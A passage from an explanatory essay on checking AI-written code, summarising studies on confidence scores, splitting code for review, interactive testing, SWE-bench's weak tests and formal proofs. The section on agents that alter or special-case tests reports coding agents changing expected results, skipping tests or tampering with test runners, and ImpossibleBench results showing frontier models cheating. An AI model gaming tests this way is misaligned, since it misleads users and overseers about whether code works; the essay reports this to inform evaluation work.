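Highlighting low-probability tokens brought no benefit. People finished significantly faster with edit-based highlights than with probability-based ones. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance (p = 0.145).

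A low probability often means that several choices would be fine. For example, a new variable can have many reasonable names, so the model gives each one a low probability. In a task to convert a number to base 7, Codex's program added an unwanted "0" to every result. The edit-based highlights marked only that "0", while the probability-based highlights marked correct words such as "if", "else" and "return".

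Even the better highlights may encourage people to stop too soon. Deleting the "0" was enough to pass the provided tests, but the program still failed in one unusual case. About the same share of people missed this case with and without highlights. Those who missed it submitted their code after an average of 6.8 minutes with the edit-based highlights and 7.5 minutes without highlights. Each average covers only two or three people, so this is weak evidence.

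The edit-based highlights also relied on edits by people who had already repaired the same code. A real tool would have to predict the edits for new code, so these highlights show only what accurate highlights could achieve.

### Whether a model's confidence predicts correct code

A tool could also give one confidence score for a whole piece of code. The score is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of answers scored at 70% are correct. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* by having older models fill in missing lines in real Python projects. When the average token probability was above 90%, only 52% of completions passed the tests.

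A model's average token probability for a function can be high even when it gives the one wrong token a much lower probability. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) gives an example of a GPT-4o function whose only fault was the comparison sign ">=". If a model gave the faulty token in a 50-token function a probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.99, the average would still be 0.98.

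To measure how useful confidence scores are, both studies used the Brier score. For each answer, take the difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score B is the average of the squared differences, so lower is better. If a share r of all answers is correct, someone who always states r as their confidence gets a score of r(1 − r). The skill score compares B with this simple strategy:

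skill = 1 − B / (r(1 − r))

A perfect predictor has a skill of 1. A predictor with a skill of 0 does no better than always stating r, and one with a negative skill does worse. Germany's weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

GPT-3.5 completed 33% of the missing lines correctly, so always stating 33% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.22, where lower is better. Using the model's average token probability as its confidence gave a Brier score of 0.41 and a skill score of −0.87. A negative skill score means the estimates were worse than always stating 33%. When Spiess and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence as a number, the skill score was −0.92.

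Some of this error is overconfidence, which researchers can reduce by rescaling the scores to match known outcomes. After rescaling, token probabilities had a skill of 0.08, so they contained some information. The model's stated confidence had a skill of 0.00. Rescaling had turned almost every stated confidence into the overall success rate, which is well calibrated but useless for deciding which code to check.

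Rescaling can also fail on a new kind of task. Spiess and colleagues tested this with another measure, the probability of the whole token sequence. When they fitted the scale to line completions and used it on whole functions, the skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28.

More recently, Rathnasuriya and Yang found similar problems. They tested four small open models, including Code Llama, and compared the success rate for all of a model's programs with the rate for the 10% it was most confident about. One of their benchmarks, BigCodeBench, has harder tasks that rely on many software libraries.

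| Model | Benchmark | All programs | Most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | MBPP, with extra tests | 46.0% | 65.8% |
| OpenCoder | MBPP, with extra tests | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| Code Llama | BigCodeBench | 6.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | BigCodeBench | 8.2% | 0% |

A team that accepted only Code Llama's most confident programs would do much better on the simple problems, but every program it accepted on the harder ones would be wrong. Training a model to follow instructions didn't reliably help either. It raised OpenCoder's average confidence in its failed programs from 0.87 to 0.92 but didn't make confidence a better guide to which programs were correct. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) also found only a weak link between correctness and confidence measures taken from a single attempt.

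Other methods do better than token probabilities. Gros and Devanbu tried to predict which lines of a program would need to change. To find out which lines were actually at fault, they had stronger models search for the smallest repair that made each failed program pass its tests. For programs by GPT-4o, the skill scores after rescaling were:

| Method | Skill for single lines |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.03 |
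| Comparing several attempts at the same problem | 0.13 |
| Asking a model to rate each line | 0.17 |
| A small predictor trained on known errors | 0.19 to 0.22 |

The trained predictor uses a language model's internal representation of the code, and it works even when that model is much smaller than the one that wrote the code. But these scores come from tests on the same kinds of problems it was trained on. When it was tested on functions from real projects without having trained on any, its skill was only 0.05 to 0.08. This case matters most to programmers. GPT-4o is also far behind current models, whose remaining errors may be harder to predict.

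### When a direct and a decomposed answer disagree

Another possible warning sign is a model giving different answers when it solves a task whole and in parts. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tested this with factual questions, not code. One of their questions is which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. Split into parts, the task is to name the founding members, then their capitals, then the northernmost of those capitals.

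Nine models answered 1,433 questions from memory. Breaking the questions into smaller ones made most of the smaller models more accurate but helped the strongest ones, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, little or not at all. Disagreement between the direct answer and the one reached through smaller questions was still a useful sign of error, particularly for the strongest models. A rule that replaced the direct answer with "I don't know" whenever the two disagreed detected errors better than standard measures of uncertainty.

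For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the paper sometimes found more than 50 times as many correct direct answers in cases of agreement as in cases of disagreement. This is less impressive than it looks, since the ratio can be high just because the answers usually agree. If 90% of answers agreed whether or not they were correct, the ratio would be 9, even though agreement would be no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper's comparison with other error detectors is better evidence.

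The same check would be easy to try on code. A user could request a function once as a whole and once in units, then run both versions on many inputs and investigate any difference. They wouldn't need to know the right outputs. If one version of the close-readings function compared only neighbours and the other compared all pairs, the two would give different results on the list [1.0, 5.0, 1.2].

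Disagreement between a model's answers might be a less reliable warning of errors in code than in factual questions. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that a model tends to repeat facts it knows and vary its guesses, but a model may misread a programming request the same way each time. Two versions of the code would then give the same wrong result.

There could also be false alarms, because a programmer's assistant may plan badly, whereas the researchers checked every decomposition by hand. For example, code that followed the faulty plan in section three, for finding a number with only ones in binary, would give different results from a correct direct solution.

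## Whether smaller parts are easier for people to check

Reviewing a program one unit at a time helps only if people notice errors more easily in small units or can fix them with less effort. To see why, suppose a program has ten units, each with a 95% chance of being correct. Suppose also that the reader misses half of all errors but never rejects correct code, and that the model rewrites each rejected unit until the reader accepts it.

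Without any review, 60% of these programs would be correct. A reader who checks single units accepts 95 correct ones and 2.5 wrong ones out of every 100. So 97.4% of accepted units are correct, and all ten units in a program are correct 77% of the time. A reader who checks whole programs instead accepts a program with one fault half the time, a program with two faults a quarter of the time, and so on. Again, 77% of accepted programs are correct.

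The two results match for any number of units n, any chance q that a unit is correct, and any share m of faults that the reader misses. In both cases the share of accepted programs that are correct is

(q / (q + (1 − q)m))^n

| Method of review | Share of faults missed | Accepted programs that are correct | Units written per accepted program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole program | 1/2 | 77% | 12.9 |
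| Unit by unit | 1/2 | 77% | 10.3 |
| Unit by unit | 1/5 | 90% | 10.4 |

Splitting does save some rewriting, because the model replaces only the rejected unit instead of all ten. It saves more when the model is less reliable. If each unit is correct only 80% of the time, the model writes about 11 units per accepted program with unit review and 29 with whole-program review. But splitting saves little if someone repairs only the faulty part of a rejected program.

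Accepted programs will be correct more often only if m, the share of faults the reader misses, falls. If the reader misses only one fault in five when reading each unit on its own, the share of accepted programs that are correct rises from 77% to 90%.

### Repairing programs already known to be wrong

The largest measured benefit of splitting code for human readers comes from an experiment on code repair. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 30 Python programmers spent 177 hours in total fixing faulty solutions to programming-contest problems. Eleven of them were experts, including six medallists from national or international contests. GPT-4 wrote the solutions and then split them into functions with descriptions.

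The researchers split finished programs and rejected any split that changed the program's test results. Asking GPT-4 to write in separate functions from the start slightly lowered its success rate, from 18.3% to 16.7%. A team can therefore have a model write the whole program first, then give reviewers a split version.

To compare splits, Wen and colleagues defined assistive value as

∫₀ᵀ s(t) dt

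where s(t) is the share of tests that the program passes after a person has worked on it for t minutes, and T is the time allowed. A split scores well if it leads to a good repair quickly. Suppose that a program passes 40% of its tests at first and that T is 30 minutes. If a programmer fixes it completely after 12 minutes, the assistive value is 0.4 × 12 + 1 × 18 = 22.8. If the fix takes 24 minutes, it is only 15.6.

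The researchers measured this value for several splits of the same programs and asked the people who had repaired them what had helped or hindered. They put five pairs of better and worse splits into GPT-4's prompts as examples. GPT-4 then improved new splits in three steps:

1. **Critique.** It predicts what a person would find unhelpful about a simple first split.
2. **Refine.** It rewrites the split to answer the critique, producing several candidates.
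3. **Rank.** It compares the candidates and picks the one it expects to have the highest assistive value.

With these splits, non-experts fully repaired 63% of the programs, up from 30% with the original code. Experts repaired 90%, up from 57%. Non-experts took 12 minutes instead of 40 to get the programs to pass an average of 68% of tests.

People made faster and more complete repairs with the learned splits than with either of two control splits. One control mechanically turned every loop and "if" statement into its own function, which produced the most functions and the simplest ones but didn't help people much. In the other, GPT-4 split the programs using examples that the researchers had written, with no data on repairs.

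Some of the useful splits put special cases into separate functions. In one program, two functions each checked for a special case, and people quickly noticed that a third case was missing. In another, the function names made it clear that the program treated several doors independently, although the problem linked them.

Programmers couldn't tell in advance which splits would help. When they compared two splits without repairing the code, the majority of three people picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. GPT-4 picked correctly 78.1% of the time with examples and 66.7% without them. Reviewers' stated preference for a split is therefore weak evidence that it helps them.

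Splitting made little difference on easy problems, which non-experts could repair in under 25 minutes. Most of the benefit came from problems that took them more than 40 minutes. Part of this difference may be chance, because a problem can be classed as hard when the people assigned to it happen to be slow. Other people would do better on that problem whether or not it was split.

The experiment is limited as evidence about code review mainly because every program was already known to fail. The programmers could submit their repairs for testing, and they stopped once the code passed all the hidden tests or their time ran out. They never had to decide whether a program was correct, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people accept incorrect code. Wen and colleagues also note that they didn't test subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

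### Finding mistakes in small and large changes

Experiments have directly measured how well people find defects in human-written code. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) reports an experiment in which 50 people, nearly all professionals, reviewed one small and two large changes to a text editor. The researchers had planted most of the defects.

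| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Defects | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Average number found | 1.76 (59%) | 3.16 (35%) | 3.50 (35%) |
| Average review time | 8.5 minutes | 23.9 minutes | 26.9 minutes |

People spent about 16 seconds per line on the small change and three to seven seconds per line on the large ones. Large changes may be harder to understand, but people also read them less carefully.

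The defects differed between changes, so Baum and colleagues planted one type, a function call with two inputs in the wrong order, in both the small change and change A. Of the 50 reviewers, 38 (76%) found this mistake in the small change. Change A had two such mistakes. 19 reviewers (38%) found one, and 16 (32%) found the other.

With these figures, m in the ten-unit example is 0.24 for small pieces and 0.65 for large ones. Accepted programs would then be correct 88% of the time with unit review and 71% of the time with whole-program review.

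Those numbers probably overstate how much splitting helps. The small change was a complete piece of work rather than a fragment of a larger one, and everyone reviewed it first. Tiredness doesn't seem to be the main reason for the difference, since people found the mistakes in change A about as often when they reviewed it last as when they reviewed it second. But average review time fell from 30 minutes for the first large change to 21 for the next, so someone who reads ten small units in a row may also start to hurry.

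On the other hand, the results exclude 37 people who gave up during one of the large reviews. If those people struggled most, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

#### The same change in one piece or two

A fairer test gives some people a whole change and others the same change split into parts. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) did this with 28 professional developers and graduate students. The change covered about 100 lines of a game similar to Pac-Man. It gave one enemy new behaviour and moved some code that all the enemies shared. Half of the participants reviewed it in one pull request, and the other half reviewed the two parts in separate pull requests.

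| | One pull request | Two pull requests | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds | 0.66 |

Splitting didn't help people find defects, but it did reduce false alarms, such as a comment that only one class used a certain function when several did. Fewer false alarms would mean less needless rewriting, but the counts are small and di Biase and colleagues didn't correct for testing several outcomes.

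These results are compatible with those of Baum and colleagues. A 100-line change is already fairly easy to read, and cutting it in two reduces the reader's load much less than going from 490 lines to 31. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

### Mistakes that lie between two parts

Splitting code can also hide mistakes. In the small text-editor change, a function for moving a column took the old position first and then the new one, but the line that called it passed the new position first. Each piece looks correct alone, so reviewers could not have found the mistake if they had seen only one. They found it more often in the small change because both pieces were close together.

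Baum and colleagues also tested 45 of the participants on how many letters they could remember while doing arithmetic. People with better scores tended to find more of the defects that require combining information from several places (a rank correlation of 0.24). For other defects, the correlation was about zero. This suggests that memory limits people mainly when they must connect distant pieces of code. A good split would keep connected pieces in one unit, or state the connection in both units' descriptions.

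Suppose that some programs in the earlier example also have a fault in how the units fit together. A person who reads the units separately never catches this fault, while a person who reads the whole program catches it half the time. As before, unit review misses one in five faults inside units, and whole-program review misses half. Unit review then gives better results until about 29% of programs have a fault between units, after which whole-program review is better.

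Classes assembled from isolated methods, as in section three, could easily exceed 29%. Programs whose plan lists all shared data might stay well below it. A reviewer can also check the units first and then read only the code that joins them.

### Checking each step as the assistant writes it

An assistant can also show its work in stages, so that the user checks each one before the next appears. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, compared three interfaces for analysing data:

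- **Conversational.** The assistant solves the whole task, and the user can ask for changes afterwards.
- **Stepwise.** The assistant presents one step at a time, with its assumptions and the code, and the user can edit both.
- **Phasewise.** The assistant presents all of its assumptions, then a plan for the whole task, then all of the code. The user can edit each of these.

Eighteen people did six tasks each. In each task, the assistant would make two mistakes unless the user stepped in. One task was to find the top-rated Nivea products. The assistant would overlook products listed under Nivea's sub-brands and fail to clean the ratings column.

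In 31 of the 108 tasks, or 29%, people said they had finished while a mistake remained. This happened 13 times with the conversational interface, 10 times with the phasewise one and 8 times with the stepwise one. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.606), though their order is what we'd expect if smaller steps helped.

People's impressions were much more positive. They felt significantly more in control with the stepwise and phasewise interfaces and rated checking as easier. Those ratings aren't evidence that people checked better. Programmers' preferences also didn't predict which splits would help them repair code. After inspecting every step, one participant felt less need to validate the result, which could be risky if the steps don't fit together.

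#### Values shown beside each line

Another approach leaves the code whole and breaks up its execution. In live programming, an editor runs the code continuously and shows the value of each variable beside the line that sets it. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared eight people who used such an editor with nine who used an ordinary one with a button to run the code. Each person did two tasks, with five AI suggestions and ten minutes for each.

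One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the five suggestions was correct. Three of the nine people with the ordinary editor accepted a suggestion that handled ties wrongly. One never ran the code, and the other two each tested only one suggestion. One of the three also trusted a comment that described the correct rule for ties, although the code below it didn't follow that rule.

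All eight people with live values avoided this mistake. Five of them noticed the problem because they could see two pairs with the same count partway through the calculation. The final result was a single plausible pair of letters, so it didn't show the tie.

In the other task, which involved a table of data about dogs, three people with the ordinary editor ran out of time before judging the suggestions, and nobody with live values did. The difference between groups wasn't statistically significant in either task (p = 0.206 for each). Still, Ferdowsi and colleagues' observations suggest how intermediate results can help, at least when the example input triggers the error. If the text had contained no tie, the live values would have looked fine too.

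### Judging examples instead of code

Users can also check code without reading it, by judging examples of what it should do. TiCoder, a system developed mainly at Microsoft Research, generates several versions of a function and some possible tests, then runs every test on every version. It shows the user one test at a time, and the user says whether the result is what they want. For the close-readings function, the user might have to decide whether [1.0, 5.0, 5.0] with a threshold of 0.5 should give True. If they say yes, TiCoder discards every version that gives another answer, including the one in section one that skips equal values.

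To choose which test to ask the user about, TiCoder counts how many versions of the code pass each test and how many fail it, then divides the smaller number by the larger. If four versions pass a test and four fail it, the test scores 1, and either answer from the user removes half of the versions. If all versions pass, the test scores 0, and an answer that agrees with them removes none.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested this with 15 programmers. In each task, participants had to pick the one correct function from five suggestions. The other four were faulty functions from GPT-3.5. Each participant did one task without TiCoder and two with it. In one of the TiCoder tasks, they approved or rejected the results of two proposed tests, and in the other they supplied the results themselves. They could run the code in all three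 tasks.

| | Without TiCoder | Approving or rejecting results | Supplying results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |

Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001). Part of it came from having fewer functions to compare, because correct answers about the tests narrowed the suggestions to three or four. But that raises the chance that a random guess is right only from 20% to between 25% and 33%, so it can't explain most of the gain. Participants also kept the tests they had approved and could run them on the remaining functions. They reported less mental effort as well.

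A single mistaken answer from a user can make TiCoder discard every correct function. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0, and everyone who was shown that answer approved it. But half of the people who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3, which left them with only wrong functions. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend letting users skip a question.

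They also warn that people might approve 3 if the test proposed it. In another task, both proposed results were wrong and everyone who saw them rejected them, but this is too little evidence to estimate how often people accept wrong tests.

Like other methods that compare a model's answers, TiCoder can't detect a misreading that all the versions share. The user might still notice the problem when a proposed result looks wrong, but only if TiCoder happens to choose a test that reveals it.

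Small functions seem to need a manageable number of questions. An earlier paper, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), replaced the user with a program that always answered correctly. TiCoder needed an average of 1.5 questions on HumanEval and 1.7 on MBPP to propose a test that matched the intended behaviour. Fakhoury and colleagues, also using a simulated perfect user, found that asking up to five questions raised pass@1 by an average of about 46 percentage points across four models. The experiment with people shows why real users would gain less.

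### The size of agents' pull requests

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that nearly 40% of coding agents' pull requests combined several tasks, and that excessive size was among the three most common reasons for rejection. It advises developers to give an agent one small, self-contained task at a time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that some developers now block large pull requests or make contributors split them.

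Research on agents' pull requests has mostly measured whether developers merge them, not how many defects reviewers find or miss. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes two studies in which developers merged larger changes less often, in one of them for every agent. But larger changes probably contain more errors, so we'd expect more rejections even if reviewers were equally good at checking changes of any size.

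Merge rates also vary with the type of work. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), developers merged 84% of agents' changes to documentation but only 55% of their attempts to make code faster. If some types of work produce larger changes, the type of work could partly explain a link between a change's size and whether developers merge it.

The link also depends on how researchers measure size. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) analysed 31,268 pull requests from agents and 6,135 from people. Each additional commit (a saved set of edits) was associated with about 5% lower odds of merging, but the number of files or directories changed made no significant difference. Extra commits may also be a sign of trouble, since an agent adds more when its first attempt fails.

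Merging a pull request also doesn't show that anyone checked it for defects. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) examined a set of pull requests from coding agents and found that 57.7% of those merged were merged within six minutes of being created. Among merged requests with no review or comment, the figure was 80%. If developers accept small changes faster because they barely read them, small pull requests could have both a higher merge rate and a higher false acceptance rate.

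Bloomberg's system *Pomona* (2026) keeps its agents' pull requests small, and sometimes puts related work on a list for later so that a change stays easy to review. Over three months, the first team to use it accepted 32 of 39 pull requests, 28 of them without further edits. In 25 cases the reviewer approved the change without a comment. Bloomberg doesn't report how many defects surfaced afterwards, so those approvals could reflect good code, careful reading of short changes, or hardly any reading.

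## What passing tests and machine-checked proofs establish

When reviewers barely read a patch, the project's tests may be the only real check on it. Tests can miss errors and can themselves be wrong, as section one showed. A machine-checked proof can cover every input, but it only proves the property that someone wrote down.

### A wrong patch that passes

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, give an example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. An issue (a report of a bug or a request for a change) asked the developers to change how Django starts a program for working with a PostgreSQL database. The new code had to pass the password in an environment variable, a named setting that one program hands to another. In outline, the official fix and one agent's patch differ in a single line:

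```python
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)   # official fix
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd        # agent's patch
```

Environment variables must be text, so the official fix converts the password to text. The agent's version doesn't, so it fails if a site's settings give the password as the number 123456. The original test tried only the password "secret", so 25 patches without the conversion passed it.

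Programmers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the code that it runs. Here the test already ran the faulty line, so measuring coverage would not have revealed the problem. Finding it required a test with a different kind of password.

### SWE-bench Verified and stronger tests

The Django task comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue that developers resolved with a pull request. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a patch must pass two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The other passes before and after the fix, and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

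OpenAI released this version in 2024 because the original benchmark was often unfair. OpenAI gives the example of a test that required a warning to use the exact words the developers had settled on in a discussion the agent couldn't see. To select the 500 tasks, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks.

The developers had written the tests to check their own fix, not to tell every right patch from every wrong one. Yu and colleagues therefore used GPT-5 to strengthen them:

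1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the official fix and its tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of the official fix.
2. An ordinary program finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it. GPT-5 writes tests for any of these lines that no test runs yet.
3. GPT-5 writes variants of the official fix that pass the original tests but contain a subtle fault. Three model judgments decide by majority whether each variant really behaves differently from the official fix.
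4. For each faulty variant that still passes, GPT-5 writes a test that it fails. If a variant behaves correctly but fails a test, GPT-5 loosens the test.

The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025, or about a fifth. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it from first place to fifth. On 251 of the 500 tasks, at least one patch that had passed now failed. The tests from step 1 alone gave 190 such tasks. Covering more lines raised the number to 198, and using the faulty variants raised it to 251.

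We can estimate how often the original tests accept a wrong patch if we treat the new tests as the truth and assume that every patch the original tests rejected was wrong. The top agent got 37.8% of tasks wrong, and the original tests accepted its wrong patches for 16.6% of all tasks, so they accepted 44% of its wrong patches. For the other four agents in the top five, they accepted between 35% and 40%.

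Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and found faulty logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35. An incomplete fix handles the main case but overlooks an unusual one.

### Tests that ask for more than the issue

A stronger test can also reject good code. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found that the new tests for 53 of them required details of the official fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. Leaving out the 53 tasks would reduce the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683.

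Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, checked the corrected tests more closely. They needed reliably labeled patches to measure AI reviewers, and drew 60 Django patches that passed the original tests but failed the corrected ones. The table shows the results of comparing the failed tests with the issues.

| Finding | Patches |
|---|---|
| The test checked an unstated detail, such as a function's name, or was broken, so the patch counts as correct | 8 |
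| The issue doesn't require the behaviour that the test checks | 32 |
| It is unclear whether the issue requires it | 14 |
| The issue requires it | 6 |

Shen and colleagues report that the new tests reject 16.7% of all passing Django patches. If the 60 sampled patches are typical, only about 2% of passing patches fail at something the issue clearly required, and about 6% fail at something it clearly or possibly required. These estimates are rough because the sample had only one patch per task. Shen and colleagues also say that a person should redo the judgments in the last three rows, which a language model made.

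The new tests also miss errors. Of 30 patches that passed them, three were wrong on inputs that no test covered.

Whether the 32 patches are wrong depends on what counts as the specification. Yu and colleagues don't mention numeric passwords in their summary of the password issue, so a strict reader could accept the agent's patch. Someone whose site stopped working because of the patch would probably call it a bug. Developers expect new code to handle unusual cases sensibly even when nobody lists them, but they don't expect it to match an official fix that the code's author hasn't seen.

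### What maintainers would merge

A project's maintainers can better apply these unwritten expectations. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 pull requests written by AI. The pull requests came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the latest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis covered those that had passed the benchmark's tests. Maintainers weren't told which pull requests came from people.

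They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The benchmark's scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted share of tasks for which maintainers would merge the patch.

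Maintainers rejected some of the passing patches because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code, but others only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so not all of the rejected half were wrong. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually get to revise their work after a review. METR doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable patches.

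The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. They may have recognized some of the human fixes, which would make the AI patches look worse by comparison. All five models are now well behind the best.

### The benchmark's standing in late 2026

SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good measure of the strongest models. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description. One test tried to load a function named `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the issue, so a valid solution with another name would fail.

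Models can pass such tests by remembering the official fix from their training data. In OpenAI's experiments, GPT-5.2 reproduced one official fix exactly from a fragment of the issue, and models from Anthropic and Google also recalled details of fixes. A model may also fail because the test is bad. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

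OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Sound tasks can account for only about 70 points of the 80.3% score, so at least ten points come from broken ones.

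### Tests written by the same model as the code

Most new code doesn't come with tests from an earlier human fix, so coding agents often write the tests too. A model that misreads a request may then make the same mistake in both the code and the tests. Suppose it doesn't count two equal readings as a close pair. Its function will return False for [1.0, 5.0, 5.0], and its test may require False. The wrong function then passes a test that a correct one would fail. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend recording where each test came from and which model wrote it.

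The tests still catch some errors. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) studied a 21,000-line program for recovering data formats from Apple software. Claude wrote all of the code and 1,467 tests over several weeks, and Leith had both the session transcripts and the saved versions. The transcripts show mistakes that Claude corrected before saving, which earlier studies couldn't detect because they looked at saved code.

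Leith looked for cases in which a test failed, Claude edited something and the test then passed. A person checked every case that a model had classified as a real error. Sometimes Claude had broken the code on purpose to see whether a test would fail, and these cases didn't count.

| Result of writing code | Times | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No error found | 90 | 85.7% |
| The new test was wrong | 8 | 7.6% |
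| The code was wrong | 4 | 3.8% |
| The code was right but an older test needed updating | 3 | 2.9% |
| Total | 105 | 100% |

When a test exposed an error, the code was at fault in only four of 15 cases. An agent has to work out whether the code or the test is wrong, because always trusting the test would have meant changing correct code in the other 11 cases, and always changing the test would have left four bugs in place. Leith found that 89.3% of Claude's statements about the causes of problems were accurate.

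The 14.3% error rate includes only mistakes that the tests caught. If the code and its test were based on the same misunderstanding, the test passed and the case counts as "no error found". The true rate is therefore probably higher, and we can't know from a single project how much it varies. A person can reduce the risk of shared mistakes by supplying a few expected results before the agent starts, or by having a different model write tests from the description alone.

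### Agents that alter or special-case tests

A test suite is also a weaker check when the agent can see it or change it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several kinds of tampering, including changing the expected results, skipping tests and altering the software that runs them. An agent that leaves the tests alone can still write code that handles only the cases they contain.

Researchers can detect this by giving agents tasks that no honest solution can pass, so every pass indicates cheating. *Truthgate* (2026) describes one such benchmark, ImpossibleBench, whose tasks frontier models often passed, especially when they worked on whole repositories. Agents may cheat less when an honest solution exists, so these rates don't apply directly to ordinary work.

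*SpecBench* (2026) measures how far agents' scores on visible tests overstate how well their finished programs work. Its 30 large tasks range from small data-reading programs to operating system kernels, and all can be completed without cheating. Agents scored similarly on the visible tests, but the scores of weaker models overstated how well their programs worked by more. An overstated score doesn't prove deliberate cheating, since an agent may overlook what the visible tests leave out.

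This problem can also arise without an intelligent agent. Wu and colleagues describe an older system for repairing the programming language PHP, in which the program under repair also helped determine whether its own tests passed. Some of the system's patches passed without producing the right results.

Even an honest agent makes visible tests less informative if it keeps trying until they pass. Suppose it gets a hard task right on 2% of attempts, and the tests accept every correct attempt and 20% of wrong ones. A single attempt passes about 22% of the time, so the user usually sees a failed test, which is a sign that the task is too hard for the agent. If the agent can retry without limit, it always ends with a pass, and the result is wrong 91% of the time. A separate set of tests that the agent never sees or edits can restore that sign, provided the agent can't retry against them too.

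### What a proof checker guarantees

A computer can check a formal proof step by step, but someone must first state the property exactly. For the close-readings function, it could be:

*The result is True if and only if there are two positions i < j with |numbers[i] − numbers[j]| < threshold.*

To prove this for code with a loop, the proof usually needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds every time the loop starts another round. For the outer loop of the correct version in section one, the invariant is that no close pair has its earlier number before position i. The proof has three steps:

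1. **Start.** At i = 0 there are no earlier positions, so the invariant holds.
2. **Each round.** The code compares number i with every later number. If it finds a close pair, it returns True, which is correct. If not, the invariant also holds for i + 1.
3. **End.** When the loop has covered every position, the invariant rules out any close pair, so returning False is correct.

The version that skips equal values breaks step 2 because it can pass over two fives and continue. Any attempt to prove it correct will therefore fail, even if the programmer never thinks of the list [1.0, 5.0, 5.0].

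Language models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it, and the model can try again. The checker is a small program that people can examine thoroughly, so its false acceptance rate for the stated property is close to zero.

Proof checking can have a high false rejection rate, because correct code fails until someone finds a proof. Finding one used to take a lot of work. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself. Dafny finds many proof steps automatically, but users often still have to supply loop invariants and other hints.

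Proof is easiest for small units with clear contracts. A contract specifies what must be true of a function's inputs and what will then be true of its result. The close-readings function has two loops and a one-line guarantee. The rest of the program can rely on that guarantee however the loops work, and a programmer can rewrite the function without redoing other proofs as long as the contract stays the same. But the contracts must also be compatible. As section three described, programs often fail because they aren't, even when each part has a proof. Other requirements, such as a readable display, are hard to state formally.

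### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the startup Theorem published a project that used Claude to write proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

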